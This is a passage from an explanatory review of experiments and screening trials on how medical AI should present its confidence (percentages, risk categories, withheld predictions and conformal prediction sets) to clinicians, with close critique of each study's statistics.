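The label made no visible difference to trust. Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant (P = .039), and it is not good evidence that the label affected clinicians' confidence in themselves. Even with the label hidden, they were slightly more confident about those predictions than about the others, perhaps because the images were easier. Showing the label widened that gap by 0.06 points on a ten-point scale.

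Agreement mattered far more. Average trust was 7.55 when the clinician and the AI gave the same diagnosis and 4.80 when they did not.

If uncertain predictions were wrong more often, clinicians should have trusted them less. They may have overlooked the difference between "strong" and "some", or decided that it was little help in judging whether the spot was a melanoma. They may also have seen the display of uncertainty as a reason to trust the AI. The trust ratings don't show which of these explanations is correct, or whether clinicians followed uncertain advice less often.

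Between the second and third rounds, clinicians' trust in the AI rose by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%. Their accuracy hardly changed (72.3% and 73.2%). They agreed with the AI's wrong diagnoses 63.0% of the time in the second round and 67.9% in the third, a difference that could be due to chance. The third round added the certainty label, the written explanation and the outlines together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, as Chanda and colleagues acknowledge. That round also always came last, when most participants were seeing the images for the third time.

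### A prediction with its confidence, or with an explanation

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, separated confidence from explanations more clearly. They randomly assigned participants to one of four displays. The basic display showed the AI's prediction and its confidence. The other three explained the prediction with a heat map, similar images or a paragraph written by a language model. *Nature Medicine* published the study under a different title in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

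In the preprint, 623 lay people each judged whether 12 spots were melanomas or moles. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. The table shows how much the AI's help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
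| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. The language model's explanations did better overall because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects in the table stayed the same, they would do better than the basic display as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

The AI mostly helped participants avoid mistaking moles for melanomas. Their accuracy on moles rose by about 11 points. They saw equal numbers of moles and melanomas, so the overall gain of 6 points implies a gain of only about 1 point on melanomas.

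The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They had to type in up to three possible diagnoses from photographs of skin diseases, without any patient history. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. AI help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The basic display gave the largest improvement (25.8 points) and the language model's explanations the smallest (17.7), but the difference was not statistically significant (P = .27).

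Wrong AI predictions barely affected the physicians' accuracy with any display. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience, but the physicians' accuracy was already too low to fall much. Replacing a wrong first idea with the AI's wrong suggestion didn't make a physician less accurate. If physicians were as accurate on the images the AI got wrong as on the others, they would have known the right answer for only about 44 of those roughly 380 images.

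Better evidence that expertise protects people comes from 320 medical students who did the same task and relied more on the AI than physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. But this comparison is weakened by how Xu and colleagues define "deferential" participants, as those who were never right when the AI was wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would still get both of two such images wrong 78% of the time, and so be labeled deferential.

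The physicians also didn't use much of the AI's good advice. Its predictions were right about 79% of the time, but with its help the physicians' first diagnosis was right only about 33% of the time. Their three diagnoses included the correct disease about 60% of the time, so they often listed it without putting it first.

Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, writes that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". That display included the model's confidence score, so the finding doesn't support hiding the score. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that adding an explanation to a confidence score may not improve physicians' accuracy. They don't show whether the score itself helps, because no group saw a prediction with neither a score nor an explanation.

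The language model's explanations may have helped physicians know when they were right. Among physicians who saw them, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. Among lay people, the same explanations weakened this relationship when the AI was wrong.

### When dermatologists ignore a percentage

The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment corrected a wrong answer after good advice only about 10% of the time. They saw the AI's confidence as a mark on a slider, but the researchers placed the mark at random between 15 and 25 points from the end of the scale, so the AI appeared 75% to 85% certain regardless of whether its advice was right.

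The AI was right about 19 of the 24 images (79%), so these percentages were roughly calibrated on average, but they were useless for spotting its errors. Dermatologists could learn from them only that the AI was usually right, which the researchers had already told everyone at the start.

The scoring explains only a little of the participants' resistance to the AI's advice, because on average they moved only about a tenth of the way towards it. Any answer between 41 and 60 counted as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from 20 to 55 on a malignant spot got no credit for moving more than halfway to the AI's 80. The participants' final accuracy was 65%, but would have been 79% if they had copied the AI.

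The experts in Tschandl and colleagues' experiment changed their minds much more readily than the participants in Küper and colleagues' study. The display is only one possible reason, because the experts also had seven diagnoses to choose from instead of two and had volunteered through an online platform for practising skin diagnosis. Still, a large gap between two probabilities gave them a reason to reconsider, which Küper and colleagues' random percentages could not provide.

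### Which probability for which decision

These experiments provide better evidence about how to show a probability than about whether to show one, because none of them compared displays that differed only in whether they included the number. Tschandl and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison of formats, since their list and single figure came from the same network. Only the list helped people name the disease.

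The list is not the better display for every decision. For a doctor deciding whether to cut out a spot, the total probability of malignancy is more useful than the top diagnosis on the list. Suppose the network gives a spot a 60% probability of being a mole, 18% melanoma, 8% actinic keratosis, 4% basal cell carcinoma and 10% for the other benign diagnoses. A doctor who reads only the top line sees "mole", but the three malignant diagnoses add up to 30%, which is above the cutoff at which participants shown the single figure tended to switch to a malignant diagnosis.

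Tschandl and colleagues tested the list on such decisions in a small experiment. They asked 11 doctors to reconsider spots they had previously examined in person, without telling them they had seen the spots before. After seeing the list, the doctors changed "excise" to "monitor" in 7 of 45 decisions about benign spots, and the researchers report no increase in harmful changes for malignant ones. This test did not include the single figure. None of these experiments tried the obvious design of showing the total probability of cancer above the full list.

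## Breast cancer: high and low confidence in an experiment, risk categories in screening

In an experiment with breast ultrasound, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied how clinicians respond to high and lower AI confidence. The same clinicians saw the AI's diagnosis first without probabilities and then with them, so the experiment came closer than the dermatology studies to isolating the effect of showing probabilities.

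### Twenty-eight clinicians and an AI that was right 81% of the time

About 60% of the 28 American participants were radiologists. The others were oncologists or worked elsewhere in breast cancer care. They classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant in five rounds of ten images, always in the same order:

1. no AI
2. the AI's diagnosis as a bare label
3. the label with a probability for each of the three diagnoses
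4. the label, the probabilities and the location of the suspected tumour
5. the same, with areas of high and low confidence marked in the location

In the rounds with AI, clinicians used five-point scales to rate how much they trusted and agreed with each suggestion. If they disagreed, they gave their own diagnosis, and if they agreed, the researchers counted the AI's diagnosis as the clinician's.

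The researchers sorted the images afterwards by the AI's highest probability, calling 90% or above "high confidence" and anything lower "low confidence". Nobody saw these categories during the experiment. The table shows how the results for each group differed from those in the round with bare labels.

| Outcome | AI less than 90% certain | AI at least 90% certain |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | −0.163 (P = .023) | +0.103 (P = .169) |
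| Agreement | −0.186 (P = .005) | +0.108 (P = .121) |
| Accuracy | −0.087 (P = .675) | −0.015 (P = .020) |
| Time per image | +0.131 (P = .009) | −0.012 (P = .818) |

Rezaeian and colleagues write in their abstract that high confidence "substantially increased trust". Their table contradicts this, showing a rise of a tenth of a point that was not statistically significant, as they acknowledge in the results. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2026) repeat the claim in the abstract of the journal version, which has the same title.

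The effects of low confidence are better supported. Clinicians trusted the AI less, agreed with it less and took longer when it showed low confidence. The extra time was 0.131, about half of the 0.260 recorded with bare labels, though the researchers call it small. Clinicians trusted the AI 0.27 points more when it showed high confidence than when it showed low confidence. The researchers didn't test this difference because they compared each group only with the bare labels, but it would probably be significant, judging by the precision of the other estimates.

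### A probable misprint in the accuracy results

The accuracy row is harder to believe. It lists a drop of 8.7 percentage points as not significant and a drop of 1.5 points as significant. This can happen if one estimate is much more precise than the other, as with the chest X-ray displays that Tang and colleagues tested. Here, the estimate of the smaller drop would have to be about 30 times as precise, although both estimates come from the same 28 people. In the other three rows, the two estimates are almost equally precise.

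The most likely explanation is that two numbers in the row were swapped. Switching either the two effects or the two P values gives standard errors of 3.7 and 3.6 points, which fits the pattern of the other rows. If the effects were swapped, high confidence was associated with an 8.7-point loss in accuracy, far worse than the paper reports. If the P values were swapped, high confidence made no detectable difference, and clinicians did worse on images the AI was unsure about, perhaps simply because those images were difficult.

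Rezaeian and colleagues attribute the loss at high confidence to overreliance. They offer little direct evidence for this, because agreement with the AI did not rise significantly and they do not report how often clinicians accepted confident advice that was wrong. Clinicians also never gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so nobody can count how often they gave up a correct one.

### Confidence that came with the image

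Even a correct table would leave the cause uncertain, because the researchers did not choose which images received a high probability. The AI probably gave its highest probabilities to images with obvious signs, which clinicians also find easy. To isolate the effect of showing the probability, an experiment would have to show the same image to some clinicians with its probability and to others without it.

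The bare labels always came before the probabilities, so practice or fatigue could account for some of the differences. Also, 20 of the 30 images with probabilities showed the tumour's location, which seems to have lowered accuracy. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) compares the rounds of what appears to be the same experiment. Accuracy was 7.3 points lower with the location than with the bare label, and 6.8 points lower when the location also had areas of high and low confidence. Showing the location may therefore have caused some of the loss that the later paper attributes to high confidence.

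The earlier paper also contains the more useful comparison, between the label alone and the label with probabilities. Adding the probabilities changed accuracy by half a point (P = .835) and had no significant effect on trust. The true effect on accuracy is probably between a loss of 4 points and a gain of 5. So the probabilities did not help or harm these clinicians much on average, though the fixed order is a problem here too. Clinicians rated the AI as less accurate when they could see its probabilities (by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, P = .011), perhaps because the label alone had hidden the AI's uncertainty.

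### "70 to 80%" and a plausible heat map

Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, studied how certain an AI had to be before radiologists changed their minds. BI-RADS is the standard scale for reporting breast images, and category 4 means suspicious enough for a biopsy. Four radiologists in Munich classified 200 category 4 lesions on mammograms, 99 of which had been shown by biopsy to be malignant. They then saw a heat map of the areas that mattered most to the AI, followed by its prediction and its certainty, and could revise their answer at each step.

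| Help | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 74.8% | 75.0% |
| Heat map | 76.3% | 76.7% | 75.3% |
| Heat map, prediction and certainty | 79.3% | 76.2% | 77.8% |

The final gain of 2.8 points (P = .045) means five to six more correct answers per radiologist. This is a little surprising, since the network was right about only 73% of the lesions, slightly fewer than the radiologists got right alone. The radiologists must have been fairly selective about when to follow it. Each changed 21 answers on average, and 64% of the changes were right.

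All four told an interviewer that the certainty affected their trust in a prediction, and the group reported that a certainty of 70 to 80% with a plausible heat map made them revise their first decision. Jungmann and colleagues do not report how often the four actually changed their decisions at each level of certainty.

A cutoff of 70 to 80% would also be a poor rule for "benign" predictions. Even a calibrated "benign, 75%" would leave a 25% chance of cancer, far too high to skip a biopsy, and the network's certainty was not calibrated. About three of each radiologist's changes turned a correct "malignant" into a wrong "benign", while about seven turned a wrong "benign" into a correct "malignant". The mistakes had no consequences in this study because every patient had already had a biopsy.

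The experiment can't separate the effect of the certainty from that of the prediction, since they appeared together. Jungmann and colleagues also point out that radiologists who knew more information was coming may have ignored the heat map and waited. When the radiologists classified the same lesions again after six weeks without AI, their agreement with themselves was only fair to moderate. This implies that they changed roughly 20 to 35% of their answers, far more than they changed in response to the AI.

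### How a screening score becomes a category

Radiologists in a screening programme read hundreds of mammograms a week, and nearly all are normal. They have little time to weigh a percentage for each one. The software used in two very large studies converts its score into risk categories.

According to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, version 1.7.0 of ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara gives each examination a raw score from 0 to 98, based on its most suspicious finding. It then converts this into a score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each value. Scores of 1 to 7 mean low risk, 8 and 9 intermediate risk, and 10 elevated risk.

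A score of 10 is therefore a rank, like Hologic's scores. If radiologists find 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, at most 6.4% of the women with a score of 10 have a cancer that screening detects.

The categories also hide large differences. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* gives the maker's cutoffs on the raw scale and the number of cancers the maker expects in each category.

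| Category | Raw score | Expected cancers per 1,000 examinations |
|---|---|---|
| Low | up to 42 | 0.25 |
| Intermediate | 43 to 74 | 4 |
| Elevated | 75 to 98 | 167 |

The software rates the mammograms of two women who score 74 and 75 as almost the same, but the average risk in their categories differs by a factor of about 40.

The word "elevated" does not seem to have a fixed meaning either. If a tenth of examinations were classed as elevated and 167 per 1,000 of those showed cancer, this group alone would yield 16.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened, more than twice the rate found in either of the studies described below. In a population like theirs, a group with that cancer rate could contain at most about 4% of examinations.

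### MASAI: one reader or two

Swedish radiologists used Transpara in MASAI, a randomized trial with 105,934 women. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist read examinations that Transpara scored as low or intermediate risk, and two read those it scored as high risk. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. Transpara also marked suspicious findings on the images, according to Lund University.

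The marks may also have carried a number, so MASAI's radiologists may not have worked from categories alone. *AI-aided detection of malignant lesions in mammography screening* reports that Transpara gives each lesion a risk score in percent. An earlier version, described in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, marked a lesion only if it scored above a threshold that the user could set, by default 60 out of 100.

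Marks are at least close to what Swedish radiologists had asked for. For *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, Högberg, Larsson and Lång (2024) surveyed the country's breast radiologists in late 2021, and 47 of about 105 replied. Three quarters said that knowing what in the image had caused the risk score would help them judge whether to trust it. One wrote that the AI's assessments were fairly trustworthy in easy cases, but less so when the breast tissue was difficult to read. That radiologist could not tell from a single score for the whole examination which kind of case they had.

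*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives MASAI's main results. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. Almost all of this reduction comes from the rule that sets how many radiologists read each examination. If a tenth of examinations have two readers and the rest have one, 1,000 examinations need 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, which is 45% fewer. The programme could have reduced the reading this much without showing radiologists a score.

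*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists recalled 2.2% of those screened with AI and 2.0% of those screened without it for further tests. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

A higher detection rate is useful only if the additional cancers would have caused harm. Counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening or within two years of a woman's last screening, is one way to check this. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. According to ecancer, the counts were 82 and 93, and AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The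 trial showed that AI-supported screening was not worse on this measure by more than a margin set in advance, but it did not show that it was better.

Sensitivity, the share of all cancers (detected and interval) that radiologists found at screening, did rise significantly with AI, from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. With AI, radiologists found nearly 80 more cancers at screening, and 11 fewer appeared afterwards, so most of the rise comes from extra detection. The position paper counts the extra cancers as a real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible, though cancers that would never have caused harm also tend to be small. The women in the AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89), which is encouraging, but this difference was not formally tested.

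### PRAIM: "normal", an alert, or nothing

Germany's PRAIM study was larger still, with 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the software, Vara, whose maker took part in the research. Vara calculates a score between 0 and 1 for each examination but does not show it. Instead, it uses two thresholds to turn the scores into messages.

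If Vara rates an examination as very unsuspicious, the radiologist sees the tag "normal" in the worklist. If Vara rates it as very suspicious, the radiologist first reads the images without help. An alert called the safety net then marks the region and prompts them to reconsider, but only if they found nothing suspicious. Vara tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal and triggered the safety net for 1.5%. It made no prediction for the other 42%.

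Two radiologists read each examination, which counted towards the AI group if at least one of them submitted the report with Vara's software. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive, accounted for 0.6 of the one additional cancer per 1,000 women, so overdiagnosis is a more pressing question here than in MASAI. Eisemann and colleagues leave interval cancers to a follow-up after two to three years.

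The adjustment matters a great deal because PRAIM was not randomized. Radiologists chose the software for each examination, and some used Vara to read the ones tagged "normal" and then switched to another program for the rest. The AI group therefore contained more women at low risk. Without adjustment, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group, a difference of only about 8%. The correction is still reasonable. Among women whose examinations were not tagged "normal", radiologists found 15.7 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 12.5 in the control group.

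A widely quoted workload reduction of 56.7% is hypothetical. It would apply if nobody read the examinations tagged "normal", but radiologists in PRAIM read them all. If those examinations had gone unread, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. The researchers did measure reading time, which averaged 39 seconds for examinations tagged "normal" and 67 seconds for the others.

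MASAI and PRAIM compared screening with AI to screening without it. They show that coarse output can work at scale, but not that it works better than a percentage, because neither study compared one display with another. Categories also suit these decisions unusually well. MASAI's score was used to choose between one reader and two, much as the retinal software only refers patients or clears them.

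### How radiologists responded to the categories

PRAIM's records show what radiologists did when they saw each category. The worry is that a "normal" tag makes them careless. Vara also calculated predictions for the control group, so the two groups can be compared on the examinations it classified as normal.

| Examinations Vara classed as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
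| Discussed at a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Woman recalled for tests | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 (1.3 per 10,000) | 25 (2.3 per 10,000) |

Radiologists were as willing to question these examinations with the tag as without it. These unadjusted figures show no sign that the tag reduces unnecessary recalls by exploiting automation bias, as Eisemann and colleagues suggest it may. In the AI group, 20 of the 1,905 recalls of women whose examinations were tagged normal led to a cancer diagnosis (about 1 in 95), compared with about 1 in 6 of the other recalls.

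The last row is less reassuring, because radiologists in the AI group found fewer cancers among these women. They could have read too quickly and missed some. The difference could also reflect which examinations they chose to read with Vara, or chance, since it depends on a handful of cases. Data on interval cancers among women tagged "normal" would help to explain it.

Radiologists resisted the alerts much more than the tags. The safety-net alert appeared for 2,233 examinations that a radiologist had judged unsuspicious, and radiologists accepted it in 1,077 of them (48%). The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also correct. The alerts showed no score, so radiologists had only the marked region to judge them by.

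## Hiding only the unreliable predictions: an experiment in acute respiratory failure

Vara made no prediction for the 42% of mammograms in PRAIM that scored between its two thresholds. Withholding uncertain predictions is a compromise between showing every score and showing none. Researchers call this selective prediction when the software also shows users when it is withholding a prediction. Selective prediction might satisfy the radiologist who complained in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* that "the software will never say that it doesn't know".

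When a system hides its unreliable predictions, the ones it still shows are usually more accurate. *Psychosis Prognosis Predictor* describes a model that predicts whether patients will recover from a first episode of psychosis. The model's accuracy rose as the researchers discarded more of its uncertain predictions, but fewer patients received a prediction. Evaluations of selective prediction generally assume that clinicians will decide about the remaining patients as well as they would have without AI. An experiment with 259 hospital clinicians tested that assumption.

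### Nine patients, three possible causes

All the patients had acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly can't supply enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. The clinicians considered three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient could have any combination of these, or none.

The researchers wrote 45 cases based on real patients, each including the history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record and rated how likely each condition was, and their average rating determined the correct answer. Each participant saw nine cases, three without AI and then six with it. They estimated the likelihood of each condition, chose treatments and rated the difficulty of the case.

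The AI gave each condition a score from 0 to 100, and 50 or more meant "present". The scores were not calibrated probabilities. The researchers set the model's thresholds so that it would diagnose each condition as often as it occurred in their data (31% for pneumonia, 22% for heart failure and 8% for COPD). They then rescaled the scores so that every threshold was at 50.

In three of the six AI cases, all the predictions were accurate, and in the other three, some were inaccurate. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to see every score. In place of each inaccurate score, the rest saw a message saying that the model was deferring to them. To continue, they had to answer a question correctly to show they understood that the model might or might not have predicted that the condition was present, and that they should make their own assessment.

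The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could hide the inaccurate predictions. This was a good way to isolate clinicians' response to a withheld prediction, because there were no errors in choosing which predictions to hide. But no hospital's software can identify inaccurate predictions as reliably.

### Fewer false alarms, but no fewer misses

The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was inaccurate.

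| Clinicians' decisions | No AI | Inaccurate scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Absent conditions diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Present conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Necessary treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

(The treatment figures come from a later version of the analysis, which puts diagnostic accuracy 2 to 3 points lower than in the table.)

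Inaccurate scores lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 10 points, and withholding those scores restored 8 of them. The improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms. Clinicians who saw the deferral message missed about as many diagnoses and treatments as those who saw the inaccurate scores.

The researchers report that selective prediction led to relative increases of 18% in missed diagnoses and 35% in missed treatments compared with no AI. Out of every 100 conditions present, clinicians missed 39 without AI and 46 when the AI deferred. Out of every 100 necessary treatments, they missed 31 without AI and 42 when it deferred. Only the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, and its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for the share of treatments missed are 22% to 42% without AI and 31% to 53% with deferral.

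The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the increase, but probably not much of it. In the same later cases, clinicians missed no more treatments for conditions with accurate, visible scores than they had without AI (11% compared with 15%), although good advice could have hidden an effect of tiredness.

Missed treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used decision support software in their practice, but by only 2 points among the 78 who had. Clinicians may learn from experience what a deferral means. However, the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not test whether the difference between the two increases was significant.

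### A real rule hides good predictions too

Software in real use can't check its predictions against the correct answers, so it has to withhold those with uncertain scores, many of which will be right. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) applied such a rule to predictions of whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. The rule withheld 1,297 of about 150,000 predictions. Of the predictions it kept, 97.8% were correct, compared with 57.7% of those it withheld.

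In the clinical experiment, showing an accurate prediction raised diagnostic accuracy by 5 percentage points, from 80% to 85%. Showing an inaccurate prediction lowered it by 10 points, and withholding an inaccurate prediction lowered it by 2. As a rough calculation, suppose these effects also applied to a rule that withheld predictions of which 58% were right. Showing those predictions would change accuracy by 0.58 × 5 − 0.42 × 10 = −1.3 points, while withholding them would change it by −2. Withholding would therefore be slightly worse, and would be better only if fewer than about 53% of the withheld predictions were right.

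That is hard to achieve for a yes-or-no question. If a score is calibrated and the threshold is 50%, even the least certain predictions are right about half the time. Withholding predictions is easier to justify for patients unlike those in the training data, because the model may be much less accurate on them than its scores indicate.

The calculation is only rough, because each effect is uncertain by several points. Clinicians also had less room to improve on the conditions the AI got right, so accurate advice might help more with difficult conditions. That would be another reason to show the predictions.

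### Why a deferral is information

All the clinicians in the deferral group had confirmed that the message was neutral, but their diagnoses suggest that some took it as reassurance. They diagnosed absent conditions less often (21% instead of 27%) and missed present ones more often. Both changes mean they answered "no" more often, though neither was statistically significant.

The researchers offer two explanations. Clinicians may have understood a deferral as the absence of a diagnosis, or the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily and made the one whose score was withheld seem less likely.

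An invented example shows how much harm the first mistake could do. Software assesses 1,000 patients for pneumonia and defers on 200 of them.

| Display | Patients | Patients with pneumonia | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 250 | 210 | 84% |
| Low score | 550 | 22 | 4% |
| Deferral message | 200 | 68 | 34% |
| All patients | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

A deferral raises the probability of pneumonia only slightly, from 30% to 34%. But a doctor might assume that the software would have reported pneumonia if it had found any. That doctor would be treating deferrals and low scores as one group of 750 patients, of whom 90 (12%) have pneumonia.

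If the doctor gives antibiotics when the probability is above 25%, the misreading determines the treatment, and it may still do so after an examination. Signs that double the odds of pneumonia would raise 34% to 51% but 12% only to 21%, so a doctor who started from 12% would still not give antibiotics.

The assumption is natural, because a blank often means a low score. Lunit's chest X-ray software, for instance, marks nothing that scores below 15%.

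With a different model or rule, the share in the third row could be 10% or 60%, and a clinician can't guess which. The message could include this share as a calibrated probability for the group: "No reliable prediction. About a third of such patients have pneumonia." The experiment did not include a message like this.

### Withholding without a message

If the message itself makes clinicians miss treatments, a developer might want to hide uncertain predictions without telling them. The clinical experiment did not test this, but Bondi and colleagues did. They showed 198 lay people 80 photographs on which the model had deferred, chosen so that its predictions were right for exactly half.

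People were right 61.9% of the time when a message announced the deferral and 58.4% when they saw neither a message nor a prediction. Showing the model's prediction reduced accuracy, from 60.2% to 57.8% on average, because wrong predictions misled people more than right ones helped them. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the message made people concentrate harder, because it implied that the photograph was difficult.

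Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without AI), but they didn't become more accurate. One possible reason is that they had three conditions to consider, whereas each photograph involved a single question. When the score for one condition was hidden, they often still saw scores for the others, which could draw their attention away from it.

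Silently withholding predictions would probably be riskier in a hospital than in this experiment, because doctors would know that the software was running. Suppose the software in the pneumonia example displays only high scores. The screen is then blank for 750 patients, and a doctor would correctly estimate their average risk at 12%. But the doctor couldn't tell from the screen which 550 patients have a 4% risk and which 200 have a 34% risk, although the software has already separated them.

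*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, uses the standard term "omission error" for a person's failure to notice a problem because an automated system did not detect it. Hiding the unreliable predictions would likely lead to such errors, and the developer would be causing them knowingly.

The ethical problem would remain even if silent withholding improved average accuracy, because the doctor is responsible for the decision but can't compensate for a gap they don't know about. Silent withholding also fits badly with the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight. Under Article 14, as *Beyond Automation* summarizes it, the people who oversee a high-risk system should be able to understand its capabilities and limitations. A developer could explain the practice in the manual, but the doctor still wouldn't know which patients it affected.

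If the software withheld predictions at random, a blank would carry no information, but the software would hide reliable predictions as often as unreliable ones.

### Listing every plausible diagnosis

Software can also express uncertainty by listing every diagnosis that remains plausible. Conformal prediction is a method for producing such lists, called prediction sets. It works with any model that calculates probabilities and doesn't require retraining. *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification* describes the usual steps, here with invented numbers:

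1. Collect patients with known diagnoses whom the developer did not use to train the model, say 99 of them.
2. For each patient, subtract the probability that the model gave the correct diagnosis from 1. A high result means that the model found the truth surprising.
3. Sort the 99 results from lowest to highest. For a 90% guarantee, take the 90th, which might be 0.85.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis that would give a result of 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

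The guarantee holds if the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, because the new patient's result is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. So there is a 90% chance that it is no higher than the 90th of the original results, in which case the list includes the correct diagnosis.

This argument does not require calibrated probabilities. If the model's scores are poor, the cutoff adjusts and the lists get longer. That is an advantage over a percentage, which is wrong if the score is miscalibrated. But the hospital still needs data from local patients with known diagnoses, as it does for recalibration, and the guarantee can fail if the mix of patients changes.

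The 90% is also an average over patients. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have a common disease and the other 100 have a rare one. If the list includes the correct disease for 95% of the first group, it can include it for only 45% of the second and still reach 90% overall. *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (2021) proposes group conformal predictors to address differences between groups of patients.

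The average is also taken over possible calibration samples. With 99 calibration patients, a particular hospital's lists could include the correct diagnosis from about 83% to 95% of the time. With about 500, the number used in *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, the range is roughly 87% to 92%.

Guarantees against the worst errors need many severe cases, which are often scarce. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tested a method for limiting severe errors in three kinds of medical imaging. The method could certify an overall limit of 5% in two of the three, but could not certify 1% in any. A hospital would need about 300 severe cases without a single such error to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of severe cases lead to one, and more if it tested several claims at once.

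### A list compared with a number

A prediction set contains less information than the probabilities behind it. With the 15% cutoff, a spot that is 60% likely to be a mole and 18% likely to be a melanoma gets the list "mole, melanoma" if nothing else reaches 15%. A spot that is 20% likely to be a mole and 80% likely to be a melanoma gets the same list.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) suggests that when several diagnoses fit the evidence, a set may convey this better than a single answer with a confidence value. It also notes that the best way to use a set is not well defined. A doctor can compare a calibrated probability with a treatment threshold, but a set provides no probability to compare.

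Lists can also be too long. *Making AI models more trustworthy for high-stakes settings*, an article from MIT's computer science department (EECS), gives the example of a model that chooses among 10,000 animal species and lists 200 of them. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared software's lists of possible classes for cervical cell images, called prediction sets, with the sets of answers that several experts had given. The software's lists reliably included the correct class but often added unlikely ones. According to *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), earlier research found that long lists may confuse people or slow them down.

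A short list has the opposite risk. With a 90% guarantee, it can omit the correct diagnosis for up to one patient in ten, and a doctor who treats the list as complete will not look for that diagnosis.

Vazquez and Facelli (2022), in *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences*, found 14 early papers on clinical uses of conformal prediction, most of them written without input from practising clinicians.

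In the best user study, *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025), 62 cardiologists interpreted electrocardiograms with simulated AI advice. One group received a single suggested answer and the other a set of possible answers. Sets significantly improved accuracy, particularly in complex cases (Cohen's d = 0.53) and among cardiologists with less than ten years' experience (d = 0.67). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If accuracy follows a bell curve, 0.53 means the average cardiologist with sets did better on complex cases than about 70% of those with single answers.

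That is a substantial benefit, but the sets were simulated, and a real model's sets may be longer or less sensible. Folgado and colleagues also compared sets with single answers rather than with percentages, so we can't tell from their study whether cardiologists would have done even better with a calibrated probability for each diagnosis.

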